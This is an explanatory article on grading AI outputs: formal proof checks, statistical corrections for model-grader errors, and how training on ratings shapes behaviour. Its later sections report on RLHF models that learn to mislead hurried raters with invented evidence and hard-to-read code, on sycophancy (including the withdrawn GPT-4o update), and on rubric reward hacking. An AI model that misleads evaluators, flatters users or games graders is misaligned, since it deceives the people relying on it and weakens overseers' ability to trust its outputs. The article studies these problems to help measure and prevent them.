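In a formal proof, every step follows explicit rules, and a program such as Lean checks each step. A checked proof is much stronger than testing because it covers every case the statement describes. A reader can know that the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms without trusting the author or even following the argument.

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a conjecture from optimization, and the proof checker Lean accepted it (Sophie Huiberts, 2026, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*; Gil Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*). The conjecture is about polyhedra, which are flat-faced shapes, such as cubes, in any number of dimensions. It held that the number of edges one must follow to get from one corner of a polyhedron to another never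 exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. Because Lean has checked every step of the disproof, nobody has to judge whether the argument merely looks convincing.

Someone must still confirm that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. A disproof has to show:

*For every polynomial, there is a polyhedron whose longest necessary path exceeds it.*

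Suppose the author had written this instead:

*For some polynomial, there is a polyhedron whose longest necessary path exceeds it.*

The second statement is trivial because going between opposite corners of a square takes two edges, which exceeds the constant polynomial 1. Lean would accept a correct proof of either statement, because it checks only the proof, not whether the statement is the one people care about.

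The reviewer must also read the definitions behind words such as "polyhedron" and "path", since a mistake there can change the theorem. They should check that the proof assumes no extra axioms and has no gaps marked as unfinished. The reviewer must know both the mathematics and the formal language, but the statement and definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. Once an expert has approved them, Lean can check any number of attempted proofs of the same statement.

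Software verification has the same limit, because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. A medical program may be proven to always calculate 0.25 milligrams of diltiazem per kilogram correctly. If the specification omits Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, the program can still recommend the drug to a patient for whom the syndrome makes it dangerous.

### Which method suits which task

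Mechanical checks suit tasks with a precise definition of success, such as coding, calculation and mathematics. They also help with parts of other tasks. In a financial report, for instance, a program can check the totals and confirm that the quoted figures match the accounts, which leaves people more time to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable.

Critiques suit answers that a non-expert can check once they know where to look. The question about the heart patient is a good example because a published guideline answers it. If two answers compete and each has evidence the rater can open, a debate is worth trying. Several raters should then vote separately, and the developer should set aside the cases in which the raters aren't confident.

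A panel of model graders is more useful for comparing systems over many answers than for approving individual answers. It can reasonably rank two models that differ widely in quality, especially on verifiable criteria. It should not be the only check on whether a treatment is safe, because even when the graders all agree, they may share the same gap in knowledge.

Some tasks suit none of these methods. A treatment plan for a rare disease may have no guideline to consult, no program that can test it and no critique that a layperson could follow. A domain expert then has to grade it. If the expert has time for only some of the answers, the panel can help choose them, but the selection should include both answers the graders agreed on and answers they didn't.

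## Correcting scores for grading errors

When experts and a model grader have marked some of the same answers, the developer can estimate how often the grader errs. With those error rates, the developer can estimate what share of all the answers experts would pass. This corrects the average score but doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong.

### Working back from the pass rate

A grader passes some right answers and some wrong ones. Let θ be the share of answers that are right, t the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. Then:

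pass rate = θ × t + (1 − θ) × f

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (pass rate − f) / (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

The model from the opening section, here called model A, was right 60% of the time but scored 70%. Its grader passed 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The correction gives (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.60, which is the model's true accuracy.

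Grading errors can raise a score, lower it, or leave it unchanged. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time then scores 80%, because the grader accepts as many wrong answers as it rejects right ones. A model that is right 95% of the time scores only 87.5%.

The correction matters most for rare outcomes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar criticisms. The grader identified 87.1% of the pairs of similar criticisms and wrongly counted 3.2% of the other pairs as similar. At these rates, the formula changes a raw similarity rate of 6% to about 3.3% but leaves one of 20% almost unchanged. The study reports both raw and corrected figures, so readers can see that its conclusions don't depend on the correction.

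### Why each model needs its own error rates

Model B is right less often than model A but writes more fluently, so more of its wrong answers pass.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 55% |
| True acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 55% |
| Raw score | 70% | 74% |
| Score corrected with A's rates | 60% | 68% |
| Score corrected with the model's own rates | 60% | 55% |

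The raw scores put the worse model about 4 points ahead. Correcting both scores with the grader's error rates on A's answers doubles this lead to more than 8 points, because the formula divides the difference between the scores by 0.5. The models are ranked correctly only when B's score is corrected with the grader's error rates on B's own answers.

Developers may want to reuse error rates because measuring them again for each model takes more expert labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the effect of reusing them by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with known answers from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

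| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw grades | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |

In biology, the shared correction turned Gemma's small lead into a large deficit, with a 95% confidence interval from −49 to −19. The warning sign was that the gap between the two acceptance rates was 38 points for Qwen and only 9 for Gemma. In mathematics, the gaps didn't differ significantly between the models, but sharing the rates still made the comparison worse. A developer therefore can't justify sharing rates just because a small sample shows no clear difference between the models.

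Raw scores can reverse a whole ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) for questions with two possible answers, where the grader passes answers that match its own and fails the rest. Suppose every model tested correctly answers every question the grader does, plus some others. Each additional right answer differs from the grader's and fails, so the best model gets the lowest score. They also show that 90% agreement with experts guarantees the right order only for models whose true scores differ by more than 20 points.

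### Uncertainty in the error rates

A corrected score has three sources of uncertainty: the pass rate and the two acceptance rates. Lee and colleagues combine them in this approximate standard error, where P is the pass rate and N the number of answers with only a model grade:

√[P(1 − P)/N + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/(wrong answers labeled) + θ² × t(1 − t)/(right answers labeled)] / (t − f)

Suppose the grader marks 1,000 of model A's answers, and experts label another 200, of which 120 are right and 80 wrong. The 95% interval for the corrected score is about ±12 points. Grading a million more answers would narrow the interval only to ±11, because most of the uncertainty comes from the expert-labeled sample. If the developer knew exactly how often the grader accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, the interval for the original 1,000 answers would be ±6.

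Dividing by t − f magnifies errors. For model B, t − f is 35 points instead of 50, and the same amount of data gives an interval of about ±18 points. If a grader passed 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, a one-point change in the pass rate would move the corrected score by ten points. Small samples can then give impossible results, such as a score above 100%. When t and f are equal, the formula divides by zero.

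A grader that can detect some failures may still report none, which leaves nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for transaction agents that recognized about a fifth of known failure patterns and reported no failures in one batch. If it had reported a few, the developer could have estimated how many it missed. Because it reported none, only independent human labels could put a limit on the true failure rate.

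Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 expert labels narrow the interval to a full width of less than 10 points. The example is unusually favorable because the corrected score is zero and the formula cuts off the part of the interval below zero. With the same grader and a pass rate of 70%, 200 labels give an interval about 17 points wide.

It may be better not to use the grader. If the developer averaged the 200 expert labels for model A, the interval would be about ±7 points, compared with ±12 from the correction. The correction uses the labels to estimate the two acceptance rates but leaves out how many of the labeled answers were right.

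Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a grader must be for the correction to beat expert labels alone, assuming unlimited model grades. If the model being graded is right half the time, and the grader is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the grader must judge at least 85% of answers correctly. None of the seven graders tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition for that benchmark, although GPT-4.1 mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval.

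### Prediction-powered inference

A different method starts from the expert labels and uses the model grades to adjust them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the general approach, and a later version, PPI++, added a weight, w:

estimate = expert pass rate + w × (grader's pass rate on unlabeled answers − grader's pass rate on labeled answers)

Suppose experts pass 62% of the 200 labeled answers from model A. The grader passes 71% of the same 200 answers and 70% of the other 1,000, so the labeled answers seem slightly better than the rest. With the original method's weight of 1, the estimate is 62 + (70 − 71), or 61%. A weight of 0 ignores the grader and leaves the estimate at 62%.

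The best weight depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the experts'. For model A it is about 0.48, which gives an estimate of 61.5%. The table compares the methods for model A, using the same 200 expert labels and 1,000 additional grades. The intervals come from standard variance formulas and treat the best weight as known.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Raw grades, with no correction | ±3 points, around the wrong value of 70% |
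| Error-rate correction | ±12.1 points |
| Expert labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | ±7.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±5.9 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error-rate correction in large samples, even with a weight of 1. The developer has to estimate the best weight from the same expert labels, which adds some error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this error can make the result worse than using expert labels alone. To avoid this when scores are normally distributed, the correlation between grader and expert must be at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert labels, or 0.2 with 27 labels.

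When labels are scarce, another option is to rule out implausible values for the grader's error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the error rates and the true score together, but keep each error rate within a range suggested by the labeled data. This can reduce random error but introduce some bias. A version that also groups answers by the grader's confidence had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the best alternative they tested.

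#### When the labeled answers come from elsewhere

Prediction-powered inference needs expert labels for a representative sample of the answers under test. Suppose the labels instead come from an older, easier set of questions, on which model A was right 80% of the time. The grader also passed 80% of those answers, because it wrongly passed as many as it wrongly failed. With a weight of 1, the correction is therefore zero, and A's score on the new questions stays at 70% when its true accuracy is 60%.

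The error-rate correction would still give 60% if the two acceptance rates are the same on both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But wrong answers to harder questions may also be more convincing, which would raise the false acceptance rate. If the developer can get new labels, labeling a random sample of the current answers is safer than relying on either assumption.

#### Comparing two models

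To compare two models, the developer can apply the method to the difference between their scores on the same questions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives a simple rule for this case. When there are many more model grades than human labels, the method reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the human and grader score differences. A correlation of 0.6 reduces it by about 36%. In tests on six machine translation datasets, comparing systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than using separate inputs.

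This correlation is more useful for choosing a grader than average agreement with experts. A grader may agree with experts on easy questions that both models get right but be no help on questions where the models differ.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't correct every comparison. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) excluded the true value.

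### How many expert labels a grader can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any such method can achieve when the grader is no better than the model it grades. The theorem assumes that:

- experts and the grader both mark answers pass or fail;
- the developer chooses answers for expert labeling at random;
- the estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average over repeated samples;
- the grader agrees with experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

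Under these conditions, the grader can at best halve the number of expert labels needed for a given precision, even with unlimited free grades. The proof has two parts. First, no unbiased method can get more precision from n expert labels than n / (1 − ρ²) expert labels would give on their own, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's and experts' verdicts. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight reaches this limit with unlimited grades. Second, ρ² cannot exceed one half if the grader agrees with experts no more often than the model being graded is right.

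Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the grader agrees with experts on 90 of the 100. If the grader fails all ten wrong answers, its ten disagreements with the experts must all be right answers that it also failed. If it fails only five of the wrong answers, the five it passes are half of its disagreements, so it must also fail five right answers. In both cases, half the answers it fails are right, so a fail from this grader is weak evidence of an error.

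100 expert labels become equivalent to at most 180 in the first case and about 125 in the second. The grader has 90% agreement in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't show how many labels the grader saves.

In tests on the MMLU and MT-Bench benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that model grading with pass-or-fail grades reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The reduction on MMLU was often far smaller. The models are now old, but the theorem applies to newer ones whenever its conditions hold. It also applies to non-expert raters, whose labels add little when evaluating a model that is right more often than they are.

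#### Ways around the limit

The limit no longer applies if grading is much easier than answering. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could in theory make each expert label worth up to four. A grader with a reference answer or checkable rubric may exceed the limit. So could a specialized grader with plenty of training data, or a strong general model grading a much weaker one.

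The developer can also choose which answers experts label instead of sampling them at random. It can group the answers by the grader's score, have experts label some from each group and weight the results by group size. In the example with model A, the grader passes 840 of the 1,200 answers and fails 360. If experts labeled 140 of the passed answers and 60 of the failed ones, the interval would be about ±5.9 points, the same as with the best-weighted version of prediction-powered inference.

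Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend this as a simple starting point. After they divided answers into ten groups by score, the best prediction-based correction they tested reduced mean squared error by only another 1 to 5% in their main experiments. Most of the benefit from the scores had already come from choosing a balanced sample.

The developer can also collect more labels where the grader seems unsure. In one test in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), 144 labels on targeted questions gave the same precision as 200 random labels. But if the grader is confidently wrong about diltiazem, experts will see fewer of the answers they most need to check. Liu and colleagues found that unequal sampling can increase error for this reason, and that more accurate scores for individual models didn't always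 lead to better choices of the best model.

*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels collected so far to choose which answer to label next. Simply averaging these labels would bias the score, so the method accounts for each answer's chance of selection. Its added flexibility helped on some datasets but reduced precision on others.

Experts are still needed even when the answers are chosen well. Dorner and colleagues tested a combination of grouping and prediction-powered inference on leading models. Compared with grouping alone, it rarely reduced the amount of expert grading needed by more than a factor of two.

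### Reporting model-graded results

Lee and colleagues observe that developers often report a grader's raw pass rate as the model's accuracy, without an interval for grading error. Readers then can't tell whether a 4-point lead comes from better answers or, as with model B, from more convincing wrong ones.

Recent reporting guidelines call for some of the missing information. *LLJ Cards* (2026) covers the grader's version, date of access, instructions and scoring method. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also includes how the developer handled refusals and outputs that the scoring software couldn't read. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes whether the grader marked each answer more than once and whether any human check covered all the test items or only some. Fiedler adds the statistical details a reader needs to judge a correction, including both acceptance rates for each model.

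A report of model-graded results should disclose:

- the grader's exact version, date of access, settings and full instructions, including any rubric or reference answers;
- how many times it graded each answer, how the developer combined the grades, and what happened to refusals and unreadable outputs;
- who provided the expert labels, how many they provided for each evaluated model, and how the developer chose the answers;
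- the true and false acceptance rates for each evaluated model, with confidence intervals;
- the raw and corrected scores, the correction method, and whether any models shared error rates;
- a confidence interval for each corrected score and for any claimed difference between models, with a statement of which sources of uncertainty it includes.

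## Using judgments as training data

Correcting for grading errors fixes an average score but doesn't change the individual verdicts. Training uses those verdicts, so every wrong answer that a grader passes becomes an example of what the model should write.

### How a rating error becomes a habit

In RLHF, the reward model learns to predict raters' approval from any features of the text that help. Training the main model for high scores over many thousands of questions then amounts to a search for whatever raises the score. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits the search but doesn't direct it toward correct answers.

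Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and uses a confident tone in 20% of its answers, whether or not they are right. Its raters behave like those in the earlier invented example.

| | Plain tone | Self-assured tone |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 65% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 50% |

At first, raters approve 55% of the model's answers. If training makes every answer sound confident, approval rises to 71%, but the model still gets 60% right. Wrong answers that raters approve rise from about 14% to 20% of all answers.

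These raters accept right answers more often than wrong ones, so their ratings also reward correctness to some extent. But the model can get this reward only on questions it can answer correctly, while it can change its tone on every question.

### Training against hurried raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take around 15 minutes to read in full.

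In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own test cases. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers tried two reward models for reading. The task-specific model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the general one on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between this test-based reward and the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters.

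| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain why the rates rose. After training with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

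Raters took as much care with the trained model as with the original. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup, although the programming result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers than the original model did, and it invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the tests raters wrote. In one case, its program passed every test the raters tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but raters easily found its error because the code was clearly organized.

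As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correctness alone. These models gave more right answers, and their false acceptance rates rose much less. This suggests that the flaws in the approval-based rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### The critique of the reading experiment

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the model had little chance of learning to answer the reading questions correctly. During training, the software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that the shortened stories lacked enough information to settle the questions in 86% to 88% of cases.

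The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument from the model being trained, but not the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave the full stories to both the model and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with almost no change in the original experiment. (Their appendix puts the rise at 36% to 70%.)

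This run changed several things at once. In a further run, they kept the other changes but again cut the stories short for the model and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories clearly account for most of the improvement. But the pattern they had set out to explain, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. In their summary, they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, which this run contradicts. The newer model or the added reasoning must have helped remove it.

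Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in reinforcement learning software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They had kept the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source, as in earlier research on debate. They still describe the misleading behavior as unintended. The critics object that judges in the debate research had other help, and that the paper mentions neither the cuts nor the missing story.

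The defense is more convincing for the reward model than for the model being trained. A rater with three minutes resembles a judge who has not read the story. But a developer would normally give the model being trained the material it has to answer questions about, and without that material it can improve its score only by becoming more persuasive.

The critics did not repeat the human study, and their corrected run used the general reward model, not the task-specific one behind the rise from 41% to 65%, so it is unknown whether people would find the corrected model's remaining errors harder to catch. Even if they did, the model could still be an improvement. If its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% while the false acceptance rate rose from 47% to 70%, as in the original experiment, raters would accept about 20 wrong answers in every 100, down from 24.

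The programming result holds up better. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. The result still depends on ten raters and a reward that only imitated human judgment.

The reading result still shows what training does when the reward cannot depend on correctness and the model usually can't find the right answer. It doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Non-experts who rate answers about the heart patient are in much the same position as the reward model that didn't have the story, although the model they are rating may well be able to identify the right drug.

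### When training increases agreement with false beliefs

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF increases it. Suppose a user writes that diltiazem seems the obvious choice for the heart patient. The model might agree or correct the user. In an idealized version of RLHF, training reweights each possible answer according to its reward:

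new probability ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and β measures how strongly training favors high rewards. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher among answers that agree with the user than among answers that correct the user.

If the original model agrees 20% of the time and agreeing answers always score one point higher, agreement rises to 40% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2. A model that never agreed before training would stay at zero, because training can only reweight answers the model already gives. Models that are sure of a fact are therefore at less risk.

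Light training shifts a model toward the kind of answer with the higher average reward. Heavy training can shift it the other way if a few answers of the other kind have very high rewards. Suppose every answer that corrects the user scores 1, while 90% of answers that agree with the user score 0 and 10% score 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, so light training (β = 0.5) reduces their share from 20% to 17%, but heavier training (β = 2) raises it to 58%. A developer who checked only a short training run would wrongly conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

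The rewards depend on how raters choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices, light training increases agreement when the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are above zero. A few comparisons in which raters firmly reject a false claim can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false claim is obviously dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so light training would reduce sycophancy.

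Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favor agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For each question containing such a belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the theory predicts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

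The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, so it predicts the direction of the change better than its size. The researchers also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They prove that the right penalty keeps sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they have not tested it. The penalty also requires knowing which beliefs are false, and raters who think diltiazem is safe would not penalize answers that say so.

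They conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because users who hold a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. Arena voters and chatbot users who click a thumbs-up button both rate answers to their own questions.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

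OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably added to the problem because they can favor agreeable answers. Changes to memory and data freshness may also have contributed, so this evidence is not enough to conclude that the ratings alone were responsible. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

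The problem got through several checks. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check because it measured approval, which the training had just used as a reward. A model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well in it. The expert testers' doubts were more independent evidence, even though they were not quantified. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking releases over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

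The episode is clearer evidence about approval than about correctness, since OpenAI did not report whether the update gave more wrong answers.

### Do raters notice when their choices change?

A developer might try to catch rating errors by asking raters to explain their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice if the recorded choice was not theirs. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices on a separate page. For four of the pairs, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness."

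The crowdworkers did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers reported none. In 21% of cases, their explanation drew on the answer they had rejected. In another 34.5%, it matched the answer they had originally chosen, even though they didn't mention the swap. Most of the remaining explanations were too vague to trace to either answer.

Many of these raters may therefore have overlooked the swap and kept their original preference. The page showed only one answer, which made the swap harder to spot, and models rather than people classified most of the explanations. Still, the experiment shows that a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the rater made the recorded choice, let alone that the choice is correct. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

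Wu ran a similar test on fifteen model graders. When told calmly that they had chosen the other answer, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When the experimenter instead openly disagreed and argued for the answer they had rejected, the median model switched 91% of the time. A developer should record a grader's first verdict and not treat a later change as a correction.

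#### How much label noise a reward model can absorb

Wu randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a share of 160,800 training pairs to see how wrong labels affect a reward model. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved with about 16% wrong labels for a small reward model and about 33% for a larger one. But the small model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of the labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

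Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and an error swaps a fifth of the labels. A's recorded share falls to 68%, which reduces the score gap in the Bradley-Terry model from 1.39 to 0.75. The reward model still ranks A first, so its accuracy on this pair doesn't change, but A's reward advantage over B in the next stage of training is about half as large.

With half the labels swapped, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than choosing at random. The reward model's scores still rose as the number of answers to choose from increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

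Random swaps weaken the reward, but a preference for a confident tone that raters share makes it favor that tone over correctness. Testing the reward model on held-out ratings won't reveal this, because those ratings contain the same preference. The model could predict the ratings perfectly and still reward the page that recommends diltiazem. Only labels from someone who can check the answers would expose the error.

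### Model graders and rubrics as rewards

Developers can replace human approval with a model grader's verdicts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) introduced a method in which a grader scores each answer against a rubric during training, and the score becomes the reward. In the heart patient example, any answer that recommends diltiazem would lose ten points, however well it is laid out.

Gaps in the rubric matter more in training than on a benchmark. If the rubric has no criterion for the dose, a benchmark score won't reflect an occasional wrong dose. In training, the same gap means the model isn't rewarded for getting the dose right, even if it usually did before.

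*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Unlike the noise, the bias favors the same features each time, so training can reinforce those features. Training may produce answers that game the grader even if nobody intended it.

#### Gains on mathematics

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards on mathematics problems. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks for two sizes of the Qwen3 model, with thinking mode switched off.

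| Reward used in training | Smaller model (8B) | Larger model (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Correct final answer, no rubric | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Final answer plus a rubric score for each step | 72.5 | 75.8 |

Rewarding correct final answers produced most of the improvement. Rewarding a rubric score for the whole solution instead added only 1.7 points on the smaller model and 0.8 points on the larger one. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so these results are weak evidence about medicine or law, where a rubric would have to replace that check.

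Rubrics can still catch errors that a final-answer check misses. In a sample of about 1,000 solutions, those with a correct final answer had errors in 18% of their steps, while those with an incorrect one still got half of their steps right. A single reward for the whole solution treats right and wrong steps alike. When Xie and colleagues scored each step separately, the share of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% (10 of 29) to 46.7% (14 of 30) on one competition. The size of the gain is very uncertain because the samples are so small.

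#### Evidence of over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when training keeps raising the reward after true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. Xie and colleagues think this happened with the whole-solution rubric. The smaller model's answers contained an average of 0.9 self-correction phrases before training and 25.4 afterward. They also found that 48% of its answers got stuck in repetitive loops, and that these were right much less often than the rest.

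The loops are weaker evidence than they seem, because 57% of the original model's answers also counted as looping, so training with the rubric reduced the rate. The increase in self-correction is large, but the researchers don't report the figure for the model trained only on final answers, so some of the increase may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the rubric. Scoring each step separately reduced both problems, to 14.8 self-correcting phrases per answer and loops in 26.5% of answers.

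*RubricArmor* (2026) cites other research in which models learned to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers fell. Proposed remedies include combining several reward models and randomly omitting some criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Developers have adopted rubric rewards faster than researchers have tested them, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that their resistance to such exploitation is underexplored.

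A developer can look for over-optimization by saving versions of the model during training and having experts label each version's answers to the same questions. Non-expert raters also mark the answers, and comparing their marks with the expert labels gives a false acceptance rate. The figures in this table are invented.

| Stage of training | Average reward | Right answers | False acceptance rate | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers |
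|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0 | 60% | 30% | 12 |
| Early | 1.0 | 68% | 32% | 10 |
| Middle | 1.8 | 70% | 41% | 12 |
| Late | 2.3 | 66% | 55% | 19 |

A developer who looked only at the reward would choose the last version. The middle version answers the most questions correctly, but the early one misleads raters least often and may be the better choice if users can't check what they read. To find out whether the errors themselves have become more convincing, the developer should also compare false acceptance rates on questions that every version got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. Otherwise the rate could rise just because the model has stopped making its most obvious mistakes.

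### Feedback after the consequences are known

When people rate advice immediately, they have to predict how well it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that prediction. A shopper may give a chatbot five stars for finding a television with 8K resolution, then discover at home that the television doesn't have it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried collecting the feedback after the outcome instead.

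Researchers trained chatbots to advise customers who needed a product with a particular feature. The chatbot could see a table of every product's features, but the customer could not. A larger language model played the customer, so the training used no human ratings. With immediate feedback, the simulated customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. With hindsight feedback, the customer rated it after learning whether the chosen product met the requirement.

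The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the two chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 right after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
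| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest product that meets the requirement divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. On average, customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would have done better to buy nothing. They still gave slightly higher immediate ratings than the other group did.

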